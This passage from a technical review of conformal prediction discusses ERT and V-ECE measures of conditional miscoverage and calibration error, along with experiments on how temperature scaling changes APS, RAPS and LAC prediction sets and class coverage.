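the mean squared miscoverage over inputs. In the earlier example of two equally common kinds of lesion with the same forecast, coverage is 100% for kind A and 80% for kind B. Always stating 0.9 costs 0.01 on average for kind A and 0.17 for kind B, or 0.09 overall. Stating the true coverages costs 0 and 0.16, or 0.08 overall. The difference is 0.01, the square of the 10-point gap that both kinds have.

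For the average absolute gap, Braun and colleagues use a loss that depends only on whether the second model's prediction h(x) is above or below the target. The gain over the constant statement on one case is

- Z − (1 − α) if h(x) is above 1 − α,
- (1 − α) − Z if h(x) is below 1 − α,

and zero if they are equal. A model that places kind A above the target gains 0.1 on each of its cases. Placing kind B below the target costs 0.1 on each covered case and earns 0.9 on each miss, which averages −0.08 + 0.18 = 0.1. The overall gain of 0.1 is the average absolute gap, and this version is called L1-ERT. A third version, KL-ERT, uses the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. More generally, a suitable proper loss exists for any convex measure of the gap that is zero at the target.

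### Why a poor second model errs on the low side

Nobody knows p(x), so the second model's prediction h(x) has to stand in for it. On new cases, the average gain under the squared loss is then

E[(p(X) − (1 − α))²] − E[(h(X) − p(X))²].

The expected gain equals the true L2-ERT minus the second model's error, so it can't exceed the true L2-ERT. For L1-ERT, each input that the second model places on the wrong side of the target contributes its gap with a minus sign, which also lowers the result. Any second model, however bad, therefore gives a lower bound in expectation.

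The L1 and squared versions are sensitive to different errors in the second model. Suppose the model states a coverage of 1.0 for kind A and 0.5 for kind B, which exaggerates the undercoverage for B. Both stated values are on the correct side of 0.9, so the L1 gain is still 0.1. The squared gain is 0.01 for A but 0.1² − 0.3² = −0.08 for B, so the average is −0.035, even though coverage does fail.

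These bounds require new cases, because a model scored on its own training cases could simply memorize which sets missed. Braun and colleagues therefore use cross-validation:

1. Compute Z for every test case and divide the test cases at random into equal parts (five in most of their experiments).
2. For each part, train the second model on the inputs and Z values of the other parts.
3. For each case in the part left out, subtract the penalty for the model's prediction from the penalty for stating 1 − α.
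4. Average these differences over all test cases.

A single estimate can still exceed the true value by chance. In the L1 version, each test case contributes Z − (1 − α) with a plus or minus sign. With a 90% target, these contributions have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the standard error is roughly 0.3/√m for m test cases. An average gap of 2 percentage points therefore reaches two standard errors only with about 900 cases or more, even if the second model is always on the correct side.

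Over-coverage and under-coverage can be estimated separately from the same predictions. Raising every prediction below the target to the target leaves only the gain from predicted over-coverage, and lowering those above it to the target leaves only the gain from predicted under-coverage. The two gains add up to the total. As a check, Braun and colleagues tested intervals with exactly 90% coverage at every input against an 80% target. The estimates were close to the expected values of 0.10 for over-coverage and zero for under-coverage.

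When marginal coverage is on target, the average surplus equals the average shortfall, so the two L1 parts are equal and separating them adds little information. The squared parts are more informative. Suppose the target is 90%, and the sets always cover 90% of the population and never cover the rest. Both L1 parts are 0.09, but the squared parts are 0.009 for over-coverage and 0.081 for under-coverage, because the minority's coverage is much further from the target.

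The target coverage may also vary with the input. This helps in classification, where a set without randomization often can't have exactly 90% coverage. One could test whether each set's coverage equals the sum of the predicted probabilities of its labels.

### Which second model to train

On the artificial data of the previous section, L1-ERT was 0.091 for the equal-width intervals, close to the true average gap of 0.098. For the rule with correct conditional coverage, it was −0.005, a difference from zero that chance could explain. L2-ERT was 0.009 for the equal-width intervals and 0.000 for the rule with correct conditional coverage.

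In a harder variant, the spread of the outcomes tripled inside ten narrow bands that together covered a fifth of the range of the only relevant feature. With 3,000 test cases, a second model made of decision trees still tracked the drops in coverage from band to band, while clustering blurred them.

The true conditional miscoverage is unknown on real data, but second models can still be compared by their estimates of the lower bound, because a higher estimate usually means that a model has detected more of the miscoverage. Braun and colleagues built equal-width 90% intervals on eight datasets with numerical outcomes and applied seven kinds of second model to them.

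| Second model | L1-ERT | L2-ERT | KL-ERT | Seconds per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv1.1 | 72.7% | 54.0% | 59.2% | 16.0 (GPU) |
| RealTabPFN-2.5 | 72.1% | 49.7% | 55.2% | 9.2 (GPU) |
| CatBoost | 70.3% | 49.0% | 54.1% | 20.2 |
| LightGBM | 68.9% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 2.4 |
| Random forest | 67.3% | 36.9% | 35.1% | 4.4 |
| ExtraTrees | 66.5% | 30.3% | 27.7% | 3.4 |
| Clusters | 33.7% | 10.5% | 11.0% | 0.2 |

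The first two models are large neural networks pretrained on many tables. CatBoost and LightGBM build decision trees one after another, with each tree correcting the errors of the trees before it. The next two models average many separately grown trees. Each percentage is relative to the largest estimate for the same dataset across all models and numbers of test cases. The percentages can be used to rank the models, but they are not shares of the true miscoverage, which is unknown.

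Clusters recovered about half as much as the other six models with L1-ERT and much less with L2-ERT and KL-ERT. Those six differ little on L1-ERT, which only requires predicting whether coverage is above or below the target. They differ more on L2-ERT and KL-ERT, which require accurate probabilities. Braun and colleagues recommend LightGBM and L1-ERT as defaults because LightGBM comes close to the best models in a fraction of the time and doesn't need a GPU.

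They also used ERT to compare methods of building intervals. On the bank8FM dataset, the L1-ERT was 0.098 for equal-width intervals and 0.014 for intervals scaled by an estimate of the local spread. The scaled intervals were about 12% larger on average. Across their datasets, better conditional coverage often came with larger sets.

### The same measure for calibration error

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, apply this reasoning to probabilities. The statement to beat is now the classifier's forecast f(X) instead of the constant 1 − α. The second model predicts the label, and its only input is the forecast, so it acts as a recalibration method. If the classifier is fully calibrated, no function of the forecast can predict the label better than the forecast itself. If it isn't, the improvement from the best recalibration measures the calibration error. With the squared loss,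 summed over classes, this improvement is

E[Σₖ (fₖ(X) − rₖ(X))²],

where rₖ(X) is the frequency of class k among cases with the same forecast as X.

The L1 version again uses only whether the second model raises or lowers each probability. For each class k, a case contributes 1{Y = k} − fₖ(X) if the second model raises the probability of that class, and the negative of this if it lowers it. In the earlier example, the forecast is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) but the true frequencies are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). If the second model lowers melanoma and raises keratosis, each of these classes contributes 0.2 on average, so the L1 calibration error is 0.4. By the bound from the section on proofs, the stated coverage of a set can be wrong by at most half of this, or 0.2.

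This L1 loss changes direction at the forecast, so it differs from one forecast to the next. Berta and colleagues prove that no single proper loss could replace it. Every proper loss corresponds to a concave curve, and the expected excess loss from misstating a probability is the gap between the curve and a line that touches it at the stated value. Near that value, the gap grows in proportion to the misstatement only if the curve has a corner there, and a concave curve can't have a corner everywhere. L1-ERT avoids this problem because it requires only one corner, at 1 − α.

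The ordinary ECE tends to be too high because it compares forecasts with frequencies in the same data and counts chance differences as miscalibration. In a bin of 25 cases with a correct forecast of 0.8, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.06. A second model might learn this gap from its training cases, but correcting for it would not improve forecasts on new cases, on average. V-ECE therefore tends to be too low.

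Berta and colleagues show that no estimator of calibration error can be unbiased, using the example of a binary classifier that always forecasts 0.5. If class 1 has frequency θ, the expected value of any estimator based on n labels is a polynomial in θ. The true error |θ − 0.5| has a corner at 0.5, so no polynomial can equal it. The same argument applies to the gap between coverage and its target.

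To test V-ECE, they needed realistic forecasts with a known calibration error. They took the forecasts of 344 classifiers trained on real tabular data, estimated how the labels depended on the forecasts, and drew new labels from the estimated probabilities. These probabilities are exactly right for the new labels. Their default second model applies temperature scaling, then corrects the result with CatBoost.

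With more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators for all three kinds of calibration error measured. It exceeded the true value in only 5% to 10% of the trials, whereas an earlier estimator based on smoothing did so in 99%. But V-ECE underestimated the error substantially, with a median ratio of estimate to true value of 0.72 for the L1 error and 0.30 for the squared error. With two classes, the L1 ratio was 0.84, and a simpler recalibration curve did slightly better than the default. Estimators fitted and scored on the same data were better at ranking classifiers by their two-class L1 error, even though most overestimated it.

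An estimate that tends to be low can reveal a calibration problem but can't rule one out, so half of an L1 estimate from V-ECE is not a safe upper limit on the error in a set's stated coverage.

| | ERT | V-ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Event predicted | the set contains the true label | the label belongs to class k |
| Statement tested | coverage is 1 − α at every input | class frequencies match the forecast among cases that share it |
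| Statement to beat | the constant 1 − α | the forecast f(X) |
| Input of the second model | the whole input | only the forecast |
| True value is zero under | input-conditional coverage | full calibration |
| Scoring | proper loss on held-out cases | proper loss on held-out cases |
| Effect of a weak second model | estimate too low on average | estimate too low on average |

### Miscoverage among inputs that share a forecast

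The different inputs of the two second models correspond to a division of miscoverage into two parts. Let c(q) be the forecast-conditional coverage at the forecast q, which is the average of p(x) over all inputs x with that forecast. The coverage gap at an input can then be written as

p(X) − (1 − α) = [c(f(X)) − (1 − α)] + [p(X) − c(f(X))].

Now square both sides and average. Among inputs with the same forecast, the first bracket is constant and the second averages to zero, so their product drops out. This leaves

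E[(p(X) − (1 − α))²] = E[(c(f(X)) − (1 − α))²] + E[Var(p(X) | f(X))].

When marginal coverage is exactly 1 − α, the left side is the variance of coverage across inputs and the equation is the law of total variance. The first term on the right is the miscoverage that can be detected from the forecast. The second is the variation in coverage among inputs that share a forecast.

In the example with kinds A and B, coverage is 100% and 80%, so the total is 0.01. Forecast-conditional coverage is exactly 90%, so the first term is zero and the second is 0.01. Network A from the previous section had coverages of 90%, 70% and 90% at its three confidence levels, with an 80% target. If its forecasts are the true probabilities for every input, the total is again 0.01, but all of it is in the first term.

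When the sets depend only on the forecast, full calibration makes the first term easy to compute but gives no information about the second. Recalibrating the forecast as a function of itself cannot distinguish kind A from kind B, and the true V-ECE is zero in this case.

One could estimate both terms by training two models to predict Z, one from the forecast alone and one from the forecast and the whole input. The squared gain of the first model estimates the first term, and the additional gain of the second model estimates the second. Each model's gain is a lower bound in expectation, but the difference between the two gains is not. If the first model is weak, some miscoverage that is predictable from the forecast will wrongly count as variation among inputs with the same forecast.

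The default L1 version doesn't divide in this way. Suppose the target in the example were 85%, with coverage of 100% for kind A and 90% for kind B. Because coverage is above the target for both kinds, the average absolute gap is 10 points whether or not the second model can tell them apart. In the squared version, the total is 0.0125, of which 0.0025 comes from the difference between the kinds. L2-ERT is therefore better for locating miscoverage, although L1-ERT is better at detecting it.

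An equation of the same form holds for probabilities. The mean squared distance between the forecast and the true probabilities at each input equals the squared calibration error plus the variation of the true probabilities among inputs that share a forecast. For kinds A and B, whose true probabilities are (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the calibration error is zero and the variation is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. A second model that predicted the diagnosis from the whole photograph could detect this variation, but it would then be a better classifier.

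### Averaging the predicted gaps instead

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, also train a second model, h, to predict from the input whether a set contains the true outcome. Their conditional validity index is the average predicted gap between coverage and its target, |h(X) − (1 − α)|, whereas L1-ERT checks on held-out cases whether using the predicted gaps improves on predicting 1 − α for every input.

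The two can disagree when the second model has learned noise. Suppose coverage is exactly 90% everywhere, and the second model predicts 85% for half of the inputs and 95% for the other half. The index is then 0.05, while the expected L1 gain is zero and the expected squared gain is −0.0025. The index is to L1-ERT roughly what the ordinary ECE is to V-ECE. The index can also be too low, since a second model that predicts 90% for every input gives an index of zero regardless of the true coverage.

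Zhou and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, the index approaches the true average gap if the second model's predictions approach the true coverage at all inputs and the interval method becomes stable. To reduce noise, they average results over five random splits of the data and recalibrate the second model with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve.

They used the index mainly to choose between interval methods. In four simulated settings, they ranked nine methods by the index and compared the ranking with the true one. The average rank correlation, weighted towards the top of the list, was between 0.78 and 0.90. Leaving out the recalibration usually changed the rankings little, so recalibration matters more for the size of the index than for comparing methods. Logistic regression failed as a second model in a setting with nonlinear effects because it can't represent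 a region of poor coverage with a complicated shape. They suggest a rough minimum of 800 cases for ordinary problems with numerical outcomes.

On hourly bicycle rentals, equal-width intervals had marginal coverage near the 90% target, but the second model's estimates showed that coverage fell short during the commuting peaks, when demand varies most. Two methods that adapt the width to the input reduced the shortfall.

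Zhou and colleagues also checked the calibration of the second model on nine real datasets, where its ECE was typically below 0.01. This is weak evidence that the model captured the differences in coverage because, as they point out, a model that always predicts the overall coverage is also perfectly calibrated.

### Results on images

A second model can find only the failures that its training data and structure allow it to learn, so an estimate near zero may mean that coverage is even or that the second model is too weak. If coverage fails in a region so small that no test case falls into it, as in the proof of the impossibility theorem, no second model can detect the failure.

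The main tests of all three methods used tables with a moderate number of columns. For images, Braun and colleagues suggest training a tabular model on the features that a neural network extracts, or using a strong image classifier as the second model. They ran one small experiment on four image collections, comparing LAC with non-randomized APS.

| Images | L1-ERT, APS | L1-ERT, LAC | KL-ERT, APS | KL-ERT, LAC |
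|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.072 | 0.016 | −0.017 | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.191 | 0.409 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.165 | 0.098 | −0.260 | −0.068 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.150 | 0.145 | −0.216 | −0.187 |

The true KL-ERT is never negative, so the five negative estimates show that the second model's probabilities were worse than the constant statement, even where they were mostly on the correct side of the target. On CIFAR-100, which score is better also depends on which of the two versions is used. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of empty sets under LAC. An empty set has zero coverage, which KL-ERT penalizes far more heavily than L1-ERT.

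The lower L1 values for LAC may not mean better conditional coverage. If each image has only one possible label, the true average gap is the same for every deterministic rule at a given marginal coverage, as the previous section explained. Differences in L1-ERT then depend on how easily the second model can predict the misses, which is useful to know but depends on both the rule and the second model.

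Braun and colleagues conclude that both scores remain far from conditional coverage on these images. They believe calibrating the classifier improves conditional coverage, but the experiment did not compare coverage before and after calibration.

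## Experiments that calibrate the classifier and then measure coverage

Three studies compared prediction sets before and after calibrating the classifier. With APS and RAPS, which add up the probabilities in the forecast, temperature scaling usually made the sets larger. It also made coverage somewhat more even across classes in the two studies that measured coverage by class. With LAC, which uses one probability at a time, temperature scaling changed little. None of the three studies reports coverage by confidence, although temperature scaling is meant to correct confidence.

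### One temperature on six networks

In *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, Dabah and Tirer tested two networks on each of three image collections. For each of the 100 random data splits mentioned earlier, they chose the temperature that minimized the ECE. They used the randomized versions of APS and RAPS.

The table gives their results for a 90% target, before and after temperature scaling. The gap is the average distance, in percentage points, from the target in the worst 5% of classes.

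| Images and network | Fitted T | Size, LAC | Size, APS | Size, RAPS | Gap, LAC | Gap, APS | Gap, RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 | 23.1 → 23.9 | 16.0 → 13.8 | 17.6 → 15.2 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 1.02 | 2.73 → 2.76 | 9.6 → 11.3 | 4.70 → 4.88 | 24.9 → 25.2 | 15.7 → 14.9 | 18.0 → 17.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 | 13.9 → 12.9 | 12.6 → 9.0 | 11.7 → 7.9 |
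| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 1.47 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 4.26 → 6.51 | 2.98 → 4.27 | 11.5 → 12.2 | 9.5 → 7.8 | 9.7 → 8.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 | 11.1 → 11.2 | 5.0 → 2.4 | 4.8 → 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 1.80 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 1.03 → 1.11 | 0.94 → 1.05 | 9.5 → 9.1 | 3.0 → 2.2 | 2.8 → 2.2 |

Marginal coverage stayed within 0.1 points of the target, as expected from the conformal guarantee. With APS and RAPS, the sets grew and the gap shrank for all six networks. With LAC, set sizes changed by at most 0.07 labels, and the gap grew for four networks and shrank for two. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 8 points on CIFAR-100 and 2 on CIFAR-10, so the scaled APS and RAPS gaps on those datasets are close to the lowest values this measure can give.

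The growth in set size came from many images, not a few outliers. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, about a third of the images received larger sets after scaling, and about half received sets of the same size. The rest received smaller sets, but these shrank by much less than the larger sets grew.

The result for DenseNet121 on ImageNet is less certain. A temperature of 1.02 hardly changes the forecast, yet APS sets grew from 9.6 to 11.3 labels after scaling. When Dabah and Tirer set the thresholds on a fifth of the images instead of a tenth, the sets had 13.1 labels before scaling and 13.3 after. Doubling the threshold data thus added 3.5 labels to the unscaled sets, while scaling added at most 1.7.

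APS showed the same pattern with a 95% target. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, APS sets grew from 11.1 to 16.2 labels and the gap fell from 8.8 to 4.9 points. But LAC sets for this network shrank from 3.97 to 2.21 labels, so the size of LAC sets does not always stay the same after temperature scaling.

### Why flattening the forecast changes the sets

Suppose a network's raw outputs for nevus, melanoma and keratosis are (2, 1, 0). Without randomization, the APS score of a label is its probability plus the probabilities of all labels ranked above it.

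| | Nevus | Melanoma | Keratosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at T = 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| APS score at T = 1 | 0.665 | 0.910 | 1 |
| Probability at T = 1.5 | 0.563 | 0.289 | 0.148 |
| APS score at T = 1.5 | 0.563 | 0.852 | 1 |

If the threshold is 0.90 at T = 1, the set is {nevus}. At T = 1.5, melanoma's score falls to 0.852. Melanoma would enter the set if the threshold stayed at 0.90, but the threshold is computed from the scores of true labels in the threshold data, and these fall too. Melanoma enters if the threshold drops to 0.87 but stays out if it drops to 0.84. If the threshold had instead started at 0.92, a drop to 0.84 would have removed melanoma from the set. A set therefore grows only if the scores of labels outside it fall far enough relative to the threshold.

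Dabah and Tirer prove the first part of this. Raising the temperature never increases the total probability of a forecast's top L labels. The ratio of a higher-ranked probability to a lower-ranked one is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T), which moves towards 1 as T rises. Every label outside the top L therefore gains relative to every label inside it, so the share of the top L shrinks. This lowers the score of every true label in the threshold data, so the threshold can't rise. The same argument applies to randomized APS if each case keeps its random number, because a randomized score is a weighted average of two neighbouring running totals. It also applies to RAPS, whose penalty depends only on the order of the labels.

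In Dabah and Tirer's explanation of the larger sets, hard cases with no dominant label determine the threshold. Typical inputs do have a dominant label, and flattening lowers their running totals more than those of the hard cases, so more labels fit under the threshold. They point out that the falling threshold doesn't itself explain the larger sets, because subtracting the same constant from every score would lower the threshold without changing any set.

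Their theorem assumes that the same hard case sets the threshold before and after scaling. Making that case's forecast slightly more peaked then increases the drop in the running total if T exceeds a bound that is always greater than √L ÷ p₁, where p₁ is the case's top probability. For p₁ = 0.4 and L = 2, the bound is above 3.5, but the temperatures fitted in the experiments were between 1.02 and 1.80. The theorem therefore makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it for the fitted temperatures.

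With many classes, the tail of the forecast can make the effect much larger. For example, a 100-class network might give 0.9901 to its top label and 0.0001 to each of the other 99. Scaling with T = 1.5 changes these to about 0.823 and 0.0018. If the threshold is 0.98 before scaling, randomized APS almost always outputs the top label alone. If the threshold falls to 0.92 after scaling, the set must include about 55 labels to reach it. With ten classes the tail is much shorter, and on CIFAR-10 no average set size in the table grew by more than 0.11 labels.

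Dabah and Tirer offer a second reason for the small effect on CIFAR-10. They argue that temperature can change marginal coverage only through misclassified cases, because the set always includes the top label when that label is correct. The argument holds only if no set is empty. Their LAC sets on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.91 labels, so at least 9% were empty, and it doesn't strictly apply to them.

### Six calibration methods

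In *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared six ways of calibrating a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100. They used 2,000 images to calibrate the classifier, 2,000 to set the conformal threshold and 6,000 for testing, and repeated each experiment 20 times. Marginal coverage was on target in every case. The APS and RAPS columns give average set sizes.

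| Method | ECE | APS, 90% target | RAPS, 90% target | APS, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.79% | 4.91 | 2.56 | 11.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.62% | 6.69 | 3.58 | 12.8 |
| Platt scaling | 3.81% | 7.75 | 3.72 | 13.9 |
| Vector scaling | 4.06% | 7.35 | 3.85 | 11.3 |
| Bayesian method | 4.30% | 7.55 | 6.46 | 15.6 |
| Label smoothing | 4.39% | 11.9 | 9.50 | 19.8 |
| Mixup | 2.96% | 12.5 | 10.2 | 20.1 |

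Vector scaling applies a fitted linear transformation to the logits, and the Bayesian method averages over plausible values of the network's weights. The last two methods act during training. Label smoothing moves a little of the label's probability from the correct class to the others, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels.

All six methods lowered the ECE and enlarged the sets, and Xi and colleagues conclude that better calibration goes with larger sets. But the relation is weak among the calibrated networks. Temperature scaling had the second-lowest ECE and the smallest APS sets at the 90% target, while label smoothing had the highest ECE and nearly the largest sets. Label smoothing and mixup also produce a different network, which may rank the labels differently, so their effect on set size does not come from calibration alone.

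Xi and colleagues define Platt scaling as multiplying all logits by one number and adding another to all of them. The added number cancels in the softmax, so the method is equivalent to temperature scaling with T equal to one over the multiplier. Yet APS sets averaged 7.75 labels with Platt scaling and 6.69 with temperature scaling. Unless their code fitted a separate offset for each class, a difference of about one label in this table can come from the fitting procedure alone.

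On ImageNet, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of another ResNet50 from 3.69% to 2.24% and enlarged its APS sets from 9.06 to 12.1 labels. Xi and colleagues found no consistent effect on LAC sets. On CIFAR-100 at a 90% target, the sets grew from 2.23 to 2.34 labels for one network and shrank by 0.03 to 0.05 labels for two others.

### A temperature chosen for small sets

Xi and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3 on ImageNet and found that lowering the temperature can shrink APS sets. For the VGG16 network, for example, the average set fell from about 20 labels at T = 1.3 to about 5 at T = 0.5. The trend reverses at very low temperatures, between 0.12 and 0.2, because the computer rounds tiny probabilities to zero. Many labels then have the same running total, and the sets become very large.

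Their method, Conformal Temperature Scaling (ConfTS), automates the search:

1. Divide the held-out tuning data into two parts.
2. For a candidate temperature, compute the non-randomized APS scores in the first part and find the threshold.
3. For each case in the second part, square the difference between this threshold and the score of the true label.
4. Choose the temperature with the smallest average squared difference, then set the final threshold on separate data.

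The ConfTS loss penalizes a true label that scores far below the threshold, which suggests that the set is larger than necessary, and one that scores above it, which the set misses. On ImageNet with a 90% target, ConfTS chose temperatures between 0.52 and 0.79. APS sets shrank by 38% to 49% for five convolutional networks, and from 14.64 labels to 2.32 for a vision transformer. The gains on CIFAR-100 were much smaller, for example from 5.61 to 5.32 labels for a ResNet50. ConfTS also reduced set sizes for two language models that classified texts.

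Xi and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let K be the number of classes, and let εₖ be the amount by which the score of label k rises when the temperature falls from t₀ to t. Under certain assumptions, there are constants c and γ between 0 and 1 such that

average set size at t ≤ K − Σₖ c × (2εₖ)^γ.

Lowering the temperature raises every εₖ and so lowers the right-hand side. This proves only that an upper limit on the set size falls, and the size itself could stay the same or grow. At t₀ the limit is K, or 1,000 labels on ImageNet, where actual APS sets averaged about 10. If the limit dropped to 900, the average set could still grow from 5 labels to 8.

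The proof has further problems. One assumption requires the cumulative distributions of a label's score at the two temperatures to differ by at least a fixed amount at every score, which is impossible because both equal 1 at a score of 1. A later step excludes labels that score below the threshold, but APS includes them. The support for lower temperatures therefore comes from the experiments.

Those experiments report only marginal coverage and set size, and Xi and colleagues acknowledge that ConfTS may not help conditional coverage. Dabah and Tirer's results suggest that ConfTS could worsen coverage by class. They varied the temperature from 0.3 to 2 and found that lower temperatures gave smaller APS and RAPS sets but larger coverage gaps in the worst classes. A temperature below 1 also makes an overconfident network more overconfident.

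Dabah and Tirer propose fitting one temperature for the probabilities shown to the user and choosing another for the prediction sets. The data used to fit the first temperature can also show how set size and class coverage vary with the second. To let users change the temperature later without resetting the threshold, they computed the RAPS threshold at six temperatures and fitted a polynomial to the results. The interpolated thresholds maintained marginal coverage in three trial runs on ImageNet.

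### Newer vision models

Most of the networks in these experiments are convolutional designs from before 2018. In *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on models pretrained on very large image collections. They kept each model fixed and trained one linear layer on top of it to classify ImageNet images. The table compares T = 1 with T = 1.1 at a 90% target.

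| Model | ECE | Size, APS | Lowest class coverage, APS | Size, RAPS | Lowest class coverage, RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 2.71% → 1.37% | 6.66 → 8.34 | 52.0% → 53.8% | 2.12 → 2.19 | 38.4% → 40.9% |
| DINOv2-B | 2.85% → 1.81% | 7.50 → 10.46 | 47.6% → 48.2% | 1.67 → 1.77 | 48.9% → 49.8% |
| DINOv2-L | 2.99% → 1.81% | 6.77 → 9.67 | 50.2% → 52.2% | 1.50 → 1.59 | 45.3% → 48.7% |
| DINOv2-G | 3.66% → 2.10% | 4.08 → 5.69 | 45.8% → 48.4% | 1.44 → 1.50 | 35.0% → 37.5% |
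| VICReg (RN-50x2) | 2.34% → 2.16% | 13.49 → 16.06 | 54.9% → 55.7% | 3.89 → 3.80 | 44.5% → 44.6% |
| VICReg (RN-100x2) | 2.21% → 1.90% | 12.05 → 14.61 | 56.7% → 56.6% | 2.98 → 3.01 | 46.2% → 47.1% |
| CLIP | 2.70% → 1.63% | 9.50 → 11.11 | 55.6% → 56.4% | 3.73 → 3.53 | 41.8% → 41.4% |
| MetaCLIP | 2.63% → 1.99% | 9.43 → 11.31 | 53.5% → 54.1% | 2.84 → 2.84 | 46.7% → 46.9% |

DINOv2 and VICReg learn from images without labels, while CLIP and MetaCLIP learn to match images with text. APS sets grew by 17% to 43%, and their lowest class coverage rose for seven of the eight models, by about one point on average. RAPS sets barely changed in size, but their lowest class coverage also rose for seven models. These rises are small for a measure that depends on a single class out of a thousand. LAC sets changed by at most 0.02 labels, and their lowest class coverage fell for six models.

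Fillioux and colleagues had no proper validation set for fitting the temperature, so they tried 14 values and used 1.1 for all models because it usually gave good calibration. At this temperature, the first VICReg model's ECE fell by only 0.18 points, but its APS sets grew by 19%. This suggests that flatter forecasts enlarge the sets even when calibration barely improves.

This matters for newer models, because the fitted temperature need not exceed 1. Calibrating an underconfident network requires a temperature below 1. If the trends found by Dabah and Tirer hold in that range, this would make APS sets smaller and coverage less even across classes.

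### Waste, or the price of covering hard classes

The studies interpret the growth in set size differently. Xi and colleagues treat it as a loss, because smaller and larger sets both meet the marginal target and a shorter list of diagnoses is more useful. Dabah and Tirer describe a trade-off between set size and class coverage. Fillioux and colleagues would accept somewhat larger sets in critical applications if doing so reduces the coverage gaps between classes.

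If the larger sets are a price, one can ask whether there is a cheaper way to cover the hard classes, such as raising the overall target. The tables of Dabah and Tirer allow a rough comparison for ResNet50 on CIFAR-100:

| APS sets | Average size | Coverage of the worst classes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% target, unscaled | 5.31 | about 77% |
| 90% target, scaled | 9.14 | about 81% |
| 95% target, unscaled | 11.1 | about 86% |

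Linear interpolation between the two unscaled results gives about 83% coverage at 9.14 labels, slightly more than scaling achieved. For ResNet152 on ImageNet, the same calculation gives 79% without scaling and 76% with it. These figures assume that the worst classes all fall short of the target, and sampling noise lowers them more at 90% than at 95%, so the differences may not be real. They are no evidence that temperature scaling covers hard classes with fewer labels than a higher target would, but scaling does make coverage more even at the same overall level.

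It is also unclear whether the class gap is smallest near the calibrated temperature. For CLIP with APS, the average class gap was 5.67 points at T = 1.1, close to the minimum of 5.61 across the temperatures Fillioux and colleagues tried. The sets kept growing at higher temperatures, so size alone can't explain that minimum. With RAPS, though, the gap fell from 7.01 points at T = 1.1 to 6.42 at a higher temperature. In Dabah and Tirer's experiments, the gap in the worst classes generally kept shrinking as the temperature rose. The two studies use different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement.

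Two other results from Fillioux and colleagues count against a simple link between calibration and class coverage. Calibrating by binning instead of temperature scaling enlarged the sets but slightly lowered the minimum class coverage. They also adapted CLIP to 11 datasets using 16 examples per class. Earlier research had found that such adaptation worsens calibration, but APS sets shrank from 6.98 labels to between 2.87 and 3.52, and the average class gap fell from 9.4 points to about 6. Adaptation also makes the model better at the task, which probably outweighed any harm from poorer calibration.

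### Coverage by confidence

Confidence-conditional coverage is a more natural test of temperature scaling than class-conditional coverage, which doesn't correspond to any kind of calibration. It is closer to what the method corrects. In theory, temperature scaling can correct confidence-conditional coverage under APS even when it leaves LAC sets unchanged.

Take the two-class network from the section on counterexamples, which a temperature of 2 makes fully calibrated. With an 80% target, randomized APS gives these results before and after scaling:

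| Half of the cases | Accuracy | Confidence | Coverage, APS | Average size, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More confident | 75% | 0.90 → 0.75 | 76% → 80% | 1.04 → 1.20 |
| Less confident | 67% | 0.80 → 0.67 | 84% → 80% | 1.52 → 1.40 |

Before scaling, the threshold that gives 80% marginal coverage is 0.904. In the more confident half, the top label alone brings the running total to 0.90, so the second label is included only 4% of the time. After scaling, the threshold is 0.80, which matches the target, and both halves have the target coverage. The average set size rises from 1.28 labels to 1.30. Here the extra labels go to the cases where the network was most overconfident, but in a comparison of average set sizes this would appear only as a small loss.

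Temperature scaling can't fully calibrate most real networks, so it would not make their coverage exact at every confidence level. We can't tell from the published comparisons how close it comes, because they don't report coverage by confidence. Xi and colleagues report only set size and marginal coverage. Dabah and Tirer also report coverage for the worst classes, and Fillioux and colleagues add the average and minimum coverage by class. Studies that set thresholds by confidence, discussed in a later section, find uneven coverage after temperature scaling.

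### Corrections that use more than the forecast

Vector scaling and the Bayesian method, which are more flexible than a single temperature, also enlarged APS sets in the experiments of Xi and colleagues. A 2026 method instead uses information that the forecast leaves out. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the logits (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) give the same forecast. Recalibrating the forecast cannot distinguish between inputs that produce these logits, even if the network is wrong much more often on one kind than on the other.

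*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* recovers the overall level of the logits with a quantity called the negative free energy, which in its simplest form is

−F(x) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ).

The value of −F(x) is about 2.4 for the first input and 12.4 for the second. The method multiplies every conformal score of an input by a smooth, always positive function of −F(x), which is about 2.5 for the first input and 12.4 for the second. The second input's scores become roughly five times as large as the first's, so fewer of its labels stay below the threshold. Dividing the threshold by each input's factor would produce identical sets, so the method in effect applies a stricter threshold to inputs that appear similar to the training data and a looser one to the rest.

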